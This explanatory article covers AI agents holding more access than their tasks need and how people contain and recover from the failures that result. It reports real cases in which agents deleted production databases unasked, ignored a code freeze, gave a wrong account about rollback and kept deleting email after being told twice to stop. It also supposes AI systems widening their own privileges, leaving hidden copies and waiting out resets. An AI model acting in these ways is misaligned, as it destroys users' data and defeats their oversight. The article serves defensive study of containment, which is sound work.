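# Containing an AI system that misuses excess authority: how such failures unfold and which can be recovered from

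## What excess authority, containment and recovery mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. To act, it needs access to things like passwords, network connections, accounts and sometimes money. An agent has excess authority when it has more access than its task needs. The excess may do no harm for years, but when the agent makes a mistake, the mistake can affect anything the agent has access to. AI safety researchers study how such failures unfold and which of them people can stop and repair. They take much of their vocabulary from computer security.

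An invented example illustrates these terms. An online shop keeps a live database of customers and their orders, and a test database of made-up records on which engineers try out changes. One afternoon an engineer asks an agent to delete every customer record more than a week old from the test database, and to keep it clear of such records from then on. The agent logs in with a credential (a stored user name and password) that a colleague created two years earlier for another task and that allows deletion in both databases. At 14:00 the agent reads the wrong address from a configuration file, connects to the live database and starts deleting customers and their orders. It also sets up a nightly job to repeat the deletion. Each time a customer is deleted, the system automatically emails them to say their account has been closed. Complaints begin at 14:10, and the engineer revokes the credential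 at 14:20. The shop's last backup is from 02:00 that morning.

### Capability and authority

An agent would not have to be clever to cause this loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do under ideal conditions, from its affordances and permissions, which come from outside it. An affordance is an available means of acting on the world, such as a network connection or a payment tool. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. An agent can have either without the other. For example, it may be able to read posts through a connection to a social media site but lack permission to publish any. An AI agent's authority covers both its affordances and its permissions. In the shop, the network route to the live database was an affordance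 and the right to delete there was a permission. Taking away either one would have prevented the loss. The engineer's instruction mentioned only the test database, but no technical limit enforced it, and the live database carried out every command that came with a valid password.

An agent's authority can matter more than its ability. Suppose, using invented figures, that rebuilding the test database costs the shop $200 and losing the live one costs $500,000. A clumsy agent with the shared credential that destroys the live database by mistake once in a thousand runs costs the shop an average of $500 a run. A much abler agent whose credential opens only the test database costs at most $200 a run, even if it wrecks that database every time. The clumsy agent remains more expensive as long as losing the live database costs more than a thousand times as much as rebuilding the test one.

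The calculation assumes that a system has only the authority people give it, but a sufficiently able system may be able to expand its own. Narrow authority therefore protects best against systems that lack the skill to widen it. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent that can create accounts and manage credentials in a cloud service can raise its own privileges, and that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of agents' rule-breaking, describes a similar incident in July 2026, when agents from an internal OpenAI model found publicly exposed credentials and used them to break into another company's systems.

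Whether authority is excessive depends on the task. If the engineer had asked the agent to clean up the live database, it would have needed permission to delete data there, and the same sort of slip could have done the same damage without any excess authority. Security engineers can limit excess authority by applying least privilege, the principle of granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. For AI agents, Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether the task requires each affordance, then working through every action the affordance would make possible and using permissions to block as many of the dangerous ones as the task allows. In the shop's case, the agent would have received a credential that worked only on the test database and only for that afternoon.

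The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to certain kinds of harm, including harm to property. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. At the shop, the hazard began when the agent received the shared credential, and the incident began at 14:00. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) starts from these definitions and treats the tools available to an agent as a contextual factor, separate from the choices its developers made in building it. An investigator who follows that scheme would examine both the credential and the model, and might find the credential much easier to fix.

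### Malfunction and misalignment

A malfunction is a failure that comes from error or breakdown. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Stix and colleagues use "malfunction" for both, and "pure malfunction" for error and breakdown alone. In their example of a pure malfunction, users asked certain older language models about a rare string of characters, and the models explained the word "distribute" instead. The models were not pursuing a goal; the string had rarely appeared in their training text.

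It is much harder to tell with the shop's agent. The agent may have confused two addresses. The engineer may have left the live address in a file meant for tests. Somebody may have planted text in a customer's comment field that the agent took for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Or training may have left the agent with a goal of freeing disk space, and the live database had more to delete. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists much the same causes for harm by agents whose operators mean well: the agent misreads its goal or pursues it too far, the operator misconfigures the task, or content in the environment redirects the agent. The log at 14:10 shows the same connection, query and long run of deletions whichever explanation is true.

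Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat evidence that an agent acted separately from evidence of why it acted, and the shop's log is evidence only that the agent acted. Larger collections of cases have the same problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered 698 incidents from transcripts that users had posted online, looking for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. More severe harms were harder to attribute to scheming, because misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences could explain the worst losses at least as well.

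The size of the damage doesn't establish whether an agent was misaligned either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes, because almost any bad result can count as "unintended" if nobody specified the intention beforehand. It also notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR class unauthorised or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not harm follows. Under a definition that broad, the shop's agent was misaligned even if it only mixed up two addresses, so calling it misaligned doesn't identify the cause. Reserving "misalignment" for problems with an agent's goals preserves a useful distinction, but people will often be unable to apply it during an incident.

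The cause hardly matters for the first few minutes, because the engineer should revoke the credential under any of the four explanations, but it matters a good deal by evening. If the agent confused two addresses, correcting the file and issuing a narrower credential will probably be enough. If it has a goal nobody intended, every other copy of the same model is suspect, and so is any explanation the agent gives of its own conduct. The cause also affects what people should learn from the event. A failure that does limited harm and alerts people to a larger danger is a warning shot, and the failure at the shop could be a warning about shared passwords or about the model itself.

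### Containment and the steps around it

"Containment" has two senses in writing about AI. The older sense is keeping a system inside limits before anything has gone wrong, for instance by running it on a machine with no outside connection. Lemieux and Abouzeid use the word in something close to this sense, for all the technical and organisational controls that surround an agent. Incident responders use it for what happens after an incident has begun. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean preventing an incident from expanding. The older sense is also called confinement, so "containment" can be reserved for halting a system's harmful activity after it has begun. Giving the shop's agent a credential that opened only the test database would have been confinement, and revoking the shared credential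 at 14:20 was containment.

Some containment is automatic. A circuit breaker is a mechanism set up in advance to halt activity when a limit is crossed, and people can reset it afterwards. If the shop's database had suspended any session that deleted more than a hundred customer records in a minute, the agent might have been stopped within about a minute of starting, well before the first complaint.

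Containment is the third of five steps:

1. Detection: someone, or some monitoring program, notices a sign of trouble, here the complaints at 14:10.
2. Verification: people check that the sign points to a real incident, since a missing record could also be an ordinary mistake by a colleague.
3. Containment: they halt the harmful activity, as the engineer does by revoking the credential.
4. Neutralisation: they remove the cause, so that the incident does not resume when they lift containment.
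5. Recovery: they restore control, services and losses to an acceptable state.

The sequence comes from the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012. It divided the work into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adapted this cycle to AI, making verification a separate step and treating "eradication" and "threat neutralisation" as the same step. He was writing about catastrophes, but the steps apply equally well to a shop. In April 2025, NIST replaced the 2012 guide with guidance by Nelson and colleagues, which arranges the work under six broader functions because incidents that responders once closed in a day or two now often take weeks or months. The new guidance still includes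 containment, eradication and recovery.

NIST's examples of incidents involve an attacker who has broken in or is trying to. The shop's agent was given access by the same people who have to stop it, and a search for intruders could easily miss it because it had a valid password. The steps still apply to agents, though a sign of trouble may be harder to recognise when the activity comes from an authorised account.

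Neutralisation is the easiest step to skip. Suppose that other programs in the shop depend on the shared credential, so the engineer wants to switch it back on as soon as the data are safe. She restores the database and reactivates the password, and that night the job the agent set up deletes everything again. Gruetzemacher explains that lifting containment without neutralisation restores the situation that existed before containment. He expects neutralisation to be fairly simple when the cause is an accident, and far harder when a system is working against its operators, since such a system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines. The nightly job is a similar leftover, though not a malicious one, and finding it takes a search through everything the agent touched.

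### Three questions inside "recoverable"

People who call a failure recoverable may mean that people can regain control of the system, halt the harm in progress, or repair the damage. At 14:20 the shop's engineer has control of the agent again, but the harm continues because the mail server still has thousands of account-closure emails in its queue and will keep sending them until someone stops it. The backup repairs only part of the damage. It restores the customer records as they were at 02:00, but not the morning's orders, which the shop has to piece together from payment records.

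| Version of the case | Control regained? | Harm in progress halted? | Damage repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer revokes the credential and stops the email queue; the backup is sound | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| The credential also opened the backups, and the agent deleted them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent runs on a contractor's account that the shop cannot reach, so the shop takes its database offline | No | Yes | Mostly |
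| Before the engineer stopped it, the agent copied the customer list to a public web page | Yes | No | No |

A NIST guide graded incidents by the effort that recovery takes, and its example of a "not recoverable" incident was sensitive data that someone had taken and posted publicly. Switching off the agent that posted the data doesn't stop strangers from copying it. Containment can also add to the damage. The guide describes a malicious program that checks its network connection at intervals and wipes the disk if a responder has disconnected the machine from the network.

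Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though definitions differ on whether they can regain control. The shop hardly lost control in this sense, since the first attempt to stop the agent worked. The version with the contractor's account comes closer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they can lose at one level while keeping it at another. By that definition, the shop regained control of its agent at 14:20 but did not regain control of its business until it could ship orders again. The answer also depends on whose control is meant, because the shop's recovery will not restore what customers lost when their addresses appeared on a public page.

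An action is reversible if people can undo its effects and restore the earlier state. A failure is recoverable if people can still reach an acceptable state, not necessarily the earlier one, within a stated time and cost. Sending an email to a shop's customers is irreversible, but if the email was a mistake, a prompt apology may leave the shop and its customers in a state that both can accept. Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on the time and cost allowed. If piecing together lost orders takes three weeks, the failure is recoverable for a furniture shop but may not be for a pharmacy that fills repeat prescriptions.

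The disruption caused by containing a system also depends on entrenchment, which is how deeply the system is built into services that people cannot easily do without. The engineer could revoke the credential at once because she lost only a tidy test database and, for an hour or two, the use of some programs that shared the password. If the same agent had also answered the shop's customers and booked its deliveries, and no one on staff still knew how to do either, stopping it would have closed the shop for the day.

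## How too much authority turns an error into an incident

The shop's agent destroyed a live database after a small mistake about an address, because its password gave it access to more than the task required. Failures like this have three stages. First, somebody gives an agent more authority than it needs, usually by accident. Second, something triggers an error, which may be quite ordinary. Third, the damage grows faster than people can react, and it may reach the backups they were relying on for recovery. Customers of two software platforms have described, in enough detail to follow each stage, how agents deleted their live databases in July 2025 and April 2026.

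### How agents come to hold too much

An agent that can delete a company's records usually got that power without anyone deciding to grant it. An engineer who starts an agent on her laptop often runs it under her own account, so it can open every file she can open and use every password saved there. She needs that much access for the hundreds of different jobs she does in a year, but the agent is doing only one of them.

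Permissions also outlast the tasks they were granted for. The shop's colleague created the shared credential for a task that ended long ago, and nobody was responsible for withdrawing it. Credentials that are too broad accumulate because they cause no trouble until something goes wrong, while one that is too narrow produces an error message the same day and someone fixes it.

Agents can pass authority on as well. An agent with a large task may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of it, and the easiest way to equip them is to give each one a copy of its own credentials. Suppose the shop's engineer asks for a sales report, and the agent starts ten sub-agents and gives them all the shared credential. A sub-agent that only has to draw a chart can then delete customer records. To avoid this, the software that starts the sub-agents would have to issue a separate, narrower credential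 for each part of the work.

An agent may also be able to reach much more than people knowingly gave it access to. To find everything it can reach, an engineer would list the agent's accounts and files, add every credential in those files and everything those credentials open, and repeat until the list stopped growing. An agent given permission only to read files and send requests over the internet may be able to delete a company's database if one of the files holds the right password. Applying least privilege to an agent therefore means checking which credentials are stored on the machine as well as what the agent's own account allows.

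### What triggers the error

The shop's agent acted on the false assumption that the live database was the test one. An agent can also misread an instruction, fail to follow it, or understand it but go beyond the scope of the task. Suppose the test database blocks the deletion of a customer who still has orders. An agent might delete the orders to get around this, then switch off the check that protects their invoices. The engineer asked for neither step, though both help complete the task.

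Narrowing an agent's permissions limits what an error can damage, whereas a rule forbidding the action can only make the error less likely. In the invented example used earlier, an agent that destroys the $500,000 live database once in a thousand runs costs the shop an average of $500 a run. A written rule that prevents nine out of ten of those errors lowers the average to $50, but each remaining error still costs $500,000. A credential that opens only the test database, which costs $200 to rebuild, lowers the average to 20 cents and the worst case to $200, even if the agent ignores every rule.

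### Why the damage grows

Software acts so quickly that an error can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. According to the headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) report *'I broke something'*, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady rate, stopping the agent after a minute would still have meant losing over 24,000 files. A person deleting one file every five seconds would need almost three days to delete as many, which would give colleagues plenty of time to notice and ask why.

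The loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time before somebody stops the agent, up to the total that the agent can reach. A quick response therefore limits the loss only if the agent works slowly enough for someone to notice before it finishes. Otherwise, only the limits on the agent's authority cap the damage. Some commands, for example, erase a whole disk in one step, so nobody can stop them partway.

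Repetition adds to the damage, as it did with the shop's nightly job. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post for the cloud company Railway, Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse while trying to fix the error. He gives no figures for how often this happens, and people sometimes make matters worse too.

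Running many copies of an agent can cause many failures at once if the copies share a source of error. Suppose a thousand copies each do one run, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, the company should expect about one failure, and there is a 63% chance of at least one. But if the errors all come from one shared cause, such as a wrong address in a file that every copy reads, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all thousand copies fail together, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. A company prepared to repair one failure at a time could cope with the independent errors but might not cope with a thousand at once.

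Backups limit the harm only if the agent cannot access them. If one credential gives access to both the live data and the backups, a single error can delete both.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

On Replit's platform, people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours over nine days using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the app's database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

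heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit at that time used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, so any agent that could test a change could also alter the real records. Lemkin never chose to give the agent access to live data; this excess authority came with the platform's design. A customer could easily miss it, and SaaStr admits that it had never imagined the databases were the same.

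Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is to change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce it. On the ninth day, the agent ran database queries that came back empty, then ran commands that deleted the live data. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked", but screenshots described by SFist (2025) show that the word came from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. Nobody interrupted the deletion, and Lemkin found out afterwards.

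Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. The agent wrongly replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback, the feature that returns an app to an earlier saved version, was not available. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the answer a "lie" (its quotation marks), but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Without that information, the agent could have given a confident wrong answer without trying to conceal anything. SaaStr also accuses it of trying to hide the deletion, but the rollback answer alone can't settle whether it did. Either way, the answer nearly stopped Lemkin from attempting a recovery that was available all along.

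The accounts disagree about how the data came back. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered them himself, manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes the magazine Fast Company, credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr confirms only that the recovery succeeded. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still lists the case as one that led to a loss of production data (the live data a business runs on), so someone who counted incidents from the database alone would probably record it as a permanent loss. Heise online also reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work, but according to SaaStr, he had spent those hours building the app before the deletion.

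Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that the platform would give every app separate development and production databases and confine the agent to the development one by default. This restriction follows the principle of least privilege and would have limited the same error to test data. Replit also added one-click restoration and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

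### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of disk storage) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

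Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it had no credential at hand for doing so. It found a Railway token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed every other action in the account, including deleting live data. The agent sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Railway did not ask for confirmation. It also kept the volume's ordinary backups inside the volume itself, so they were deleted with the data, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

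The agent finished the deletion before anyone knew about it, so no one could stop it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping rental companies reconstruct three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, too late to help with Saturday's rentals. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

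When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. By that account, the agent made a false assumption and pursued its task beyond the task's scope. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this one was written after the event and may not describe what caused the action. Crane reads it as a confession that the agent broke every safety rule it had. The explanation quotes two rules word for word. One forbids guessing, which the agent said it had done. The other forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A sensible engineer would have understood that the git rule was meant to cover such actions. Still, the gap shows how hard it is to write down every forbidden action in advance. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice and that the systems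 receiving the commands have to enforce the limits.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that customers had been asking for such limits for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because these limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't claim that they restrict what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But Crane wanted to manage web addresses for his services, and if he needed to do that in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the database.

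The press also described the access in different ways. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* described PocketOS as using the agent on live infrastructure with production-level access. Information Age reported that when critics made the same charge, Crane replied that he had not given the agent access and that the agent had found it. The disagreement is partly about words. PocketOS assigned the agent a staging task but ran it on a machine where a readable file contained a token for the whole account, so the agent had that authority even though Crane did not mean to grant it.

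Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion should not have been possible, but this was how Railway's system normally worked. After another customer lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, that deletions sent by command were immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands.

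Abdelwahab also writes that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on the website. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from. His description is hard to reconcile with the employee's answer that such deletions were permanent, and it means that Crane did not know how recoverable the data was, and neither did Railway for more than a day. Public records can preserve the early, more pessimistic account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

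The agent's makers have taken little part in this argument. Crane complains that Cursor's advertised safeguards against destructive commands failed. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Replit and Railway both responded mainly by changing the systems around the agent. They separated databases and delayed deletions, and neither fix required a better model. Stix and colleagues recommend this approach generally. Their framework covers an AI system's deployment context (what people use it for and the environment it runs in), affordances and permissions.

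| Part of the framework | Questions to ask | Answers for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Is the setting high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure or the military? Could a failure spread through connected systems? | The setting was an ordinary small business, but a failure could spread to every rental desk that used its software |
| Affordances | Does the task need this means of acting? What could go wrong with each action it makes possible? | The staging job did not need the file that held the token, and the token made deletion of live data possible |
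| Permissions | What is the least that the task requires? Do the benefits of broader permissions outweigh the risks of less human oversight? | The job did not require deleting volumes, and no person had to approve the deletion |

Stix and colleagues also recommend considering the danger that a system might persuade users to grant it more authority, but this did not arise at PocketOS. The answers in the table are easier to give now than on 23 April, when Crane did not know what the token could do.

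Stix and colleagues concentrate on these external factors because researchers understand too little about how a system's capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) contribute to a loss of control. Crane could not have measured in advance how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to delete a volume when a credential failed to match, and as a customer he could not retrain the model, but he could have moved the token. External limits also work whatever the cause of an error. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers could give AI systems exactly the goals people intend. A credential that cannot delete anything protects equally against a confused agent and one with a bad goal.

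Tightly restricting an agent makes it less useful. An agent that cannot touch the live database cannot repair it, and one that needs approval for every command saves its user little time. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give systems broader permissions and higher-stakes work. They warn that this could lead to a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction would be enough to cause a loss of control. The PocketOS incident was far from that state and would count as "deviation", the mildest of their three degrees of loss of control.

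Restrictions are easier to afford if they are concentrated where the possible loss is greatest. Suppose the shop's engineer takes two minutes, worth $2, to check a command before the agent runs it, and catches every error. If the command could destroy the $500,000 live database, the check is worth making when the chance of an error is greater than one in 250,000. If it could at worst destroy the $200 test database, the threshold is one in a hundred. An agent that makes an error once in a thousand commands should therefore need approval in the live database but not in the test one. This calculation requires knowing which commands can reach the live data, and Crane did not know that.

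### Deriving permission limits from test mistakes

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose using a system's mistakes to decide which permissions to remove. Their method starts with a benchmark, a set of test questions with known answers, which would imitate the work that a defence or intelligence agency wants the system to do. The agency would run the test and pick out the wrong answers that the system gives too often to be due to chance. For each wrong answer, the agency would list the affordances and permissions the system would need to act on it, then remove those the system doesn't need to act on the correct one.

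In one worked example, an analyst cleared only for secret material asks an AI system to summarize eleven pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing. Some lines have no legible classification marking. If the system marks all of these lines top secret without telling anyone, it might classify harmless material too highly. If it uses them in the summary, whether it marks them unclassified or leaves them unmarked, it might give the analyst top secret information. The correct response is to propose a marking for each of these lines, leave them out of the summary and refer them to a human reviewer.

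Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that a system might need to carry out the wrong answers, including reading the notes, proposing markings and sending summaries. The correct answer also requires most of them, but not permission to write markings into the notes or to use unmarked lines in a summary. Removing those two permissions blocks all three wrong answers and still allows the correct one. An agency can use this method to apply least privilege without first mapping everything the system could do, and to get evidence about its own tasks that a general test would not provide.

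The example is only an illustration, because Pistillo and colleagues did not run a model on the question. They therefore have no results on how often the method finds a useful restriction or how much harm it would prevent. They acknowledge that benchmarks can be biased or unrealistic, can leave out important cases, and can give misleading results if a system recognises that it is being tested. They present the method as an addition to other safety work and assume that the agency can enforce the restrictions it chooses.

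Enforcement may be the hardest part of the agency example. The system has to read the unmarked lines to propose markings for them, and once it has read them, ordinary file permissions can't keep their contents out of a summary. The agency would probably have to split the job between one session that reads everything and proposes markings, and another that writes the summary and never receives the unmarked lines. The method also can't prevent a wrong action that needs the same permission as the right one. An agent whose job is to delete old customer records needs permission to delete customer records, and it can still pick the wrong ones.

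In the PocketOS case, a test question about a mismatched credential could easily have listed deleting the volume as a wrong answer, and the method would then have marked permission to delete volumes for removal. But Crane might well have agreed and still left the token where it was, because he thought it could only manage web addresses.

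## How a misbehaving system is detected and stopped

Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but people will sometimes overlook a credential, as Crane did. The PocketOS deletion happened too quickly for anyone to stop. Slower failures leave time to respond, and a simple model shows where that time goes.

### Harm before the stop

The time before a system stops has three parts: detecting the problem, deciding to act (which includes verifying that the problem is real) and waiting for the stop to take effect. More harm may follow because the system has already set it in motion, like the shop's queued emails. As a formula:

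total harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt) + harm already in motion

Suppose the invented shop runs two more agents. One handles complaints and starts refunding customers who aren't owed refunds, which costs $5 a minute. The other buys online advertising and starts wasting $5,000 a minute. In each case a manager notices after four hours, spends 50 minutes checking the problem and getting approval to act, then spends ten minutes shutting the agent down. The table also shows what happens if the shop gives the advertising agent an alarm, or a circuit breaker that stops it automatically.

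| Case | Detect | Decide | Halt | Harm before the stop | Harm in motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, people respond | 240 min | 50 min | 10 min | $1,500 | $100 | $1,600 |
| Advertising agent, people respond | 240 min | 50 min | 10 min | $1,500,000 | $20,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Advertising agent with an alarm | 1 min | 50 min | 10 min | $305,000 | $20,000 | $325,000 |
| Advertising agent with a circuit breaker | 1 min | 0 | 0 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

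An alarm would save about $1.2 million with the advertising agent but only about $1,200 with the refund agent, so the shop might reasonably leave the refunds to the manager. Once the advertising agent has an alarm, most of the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to stop it. A circuit breaker removes that delay. Most of the loss is then advertising that the agent has already ordered, which a faster stop would hardly reduce. To reduce that loss, the shop would have to hold each order for a few minutes before sending it, much as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours.

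The model assumes a constant rate of harm, but the rate can rise if the agent starts copies of itself. If that rate doubles every ten minutes, waiting another ten minutes allows slightly more harm than has occurred so far.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its trading software. No AI was involved, but the case is useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it in detail. Knight accepted the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

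The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a setting that switched the old code on. That code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count, and Knight had not retested the code. The server therefore kept trading after it had filled customers' orders.

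The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The final loss averaged just over $10 million for each minute of trading.

That average can't show exactly what an earlier stop would have saved, because part of the loss was harm already in motion. Knight still had to get rid of its unwanted positions after the trading stopped, and the SEC did not say how much of the loss came from that. But the positions had been growing throughout the 45 minutes, so an earlier stop would have left Knight with less to unwind. A delay can therefore add to the harm in motion as well as to the harm before the stop.

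Knight's main problem was responding to the error, not detecting it. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

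A circuit breaker could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed this limit in about a second. The screen staff used to monitor positions did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

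Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed a preset capital limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule, according to the SEC (2013).

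### Telling an agent to stop

Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, immediately knew how to respond but could not do so from where she was.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to help manage her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to look at her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails. Tom's Hardware reported that she told it to stop twice, in different words, and it carried on. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. There she ended the program's processes.

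According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, Yue said the agent had lost her original instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. That could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she sent new messages. A typed instruction stops an agent only if the software passes it to the model in time and the model follows it, while ending the process doesn't depend on either condition.

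In the model's terms, Yue detected the problem and decided to act almost immediately, so nearly all the delay came from halting the agent. She needed a control outside the agent that she could use from her phone, such as a way to revoke its access to the mailbox. The weeks with the test inbox were evidence that the agent could sort email, but a trial in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show whether the user can interrupt the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again. If the promise existed only in the conversation, compaction could remove it, as had reportedly happened to the instruction.

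### Circuit breakers and escalation

Yue could stop her agent by ending its processes on one machine. Gruetzemacher considers systems that may run in many places at once, and whose operators could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. He proposes containing such a system by cutting off the infrastructure it depends on. He lists five kinds, roughly in order of the collateral damage a shutdown would do: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities, and power generation and distribution. A system would need all five to operate worldwide, but it might survive in one region with only some of them. Containment has to stop the system from operating freely, but doesn't have to destroy it.

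He thinks the way to cut the system off depends on whether the incident is accidental or adversarial. In an accident, systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and separating them ends the problem. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents because they act automatically and people can reset them quickly. US stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety measurement goes out of range. A circuit breaker for AI should also fail safe, disconnecting the system if the breaker itself fails.

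An adversarial system would adapt to the response, and might wait for a reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level than the last and kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. He takes the idea from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but uses it more to keep responses proportionate and properly authorised than to send signals to an opponent. He argues that companies and regulators could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas escalation would need authority at the national security level.

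Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | Disruption | Example for an accident | Example for an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | An automatic switch stops an agent that exceeds its limits | Operators isolate one system and monitor it more closely |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | A regulator orders an emergency shutdown of AI systems across a sector | Authorities shut down a cloud region or cut off part of a network |
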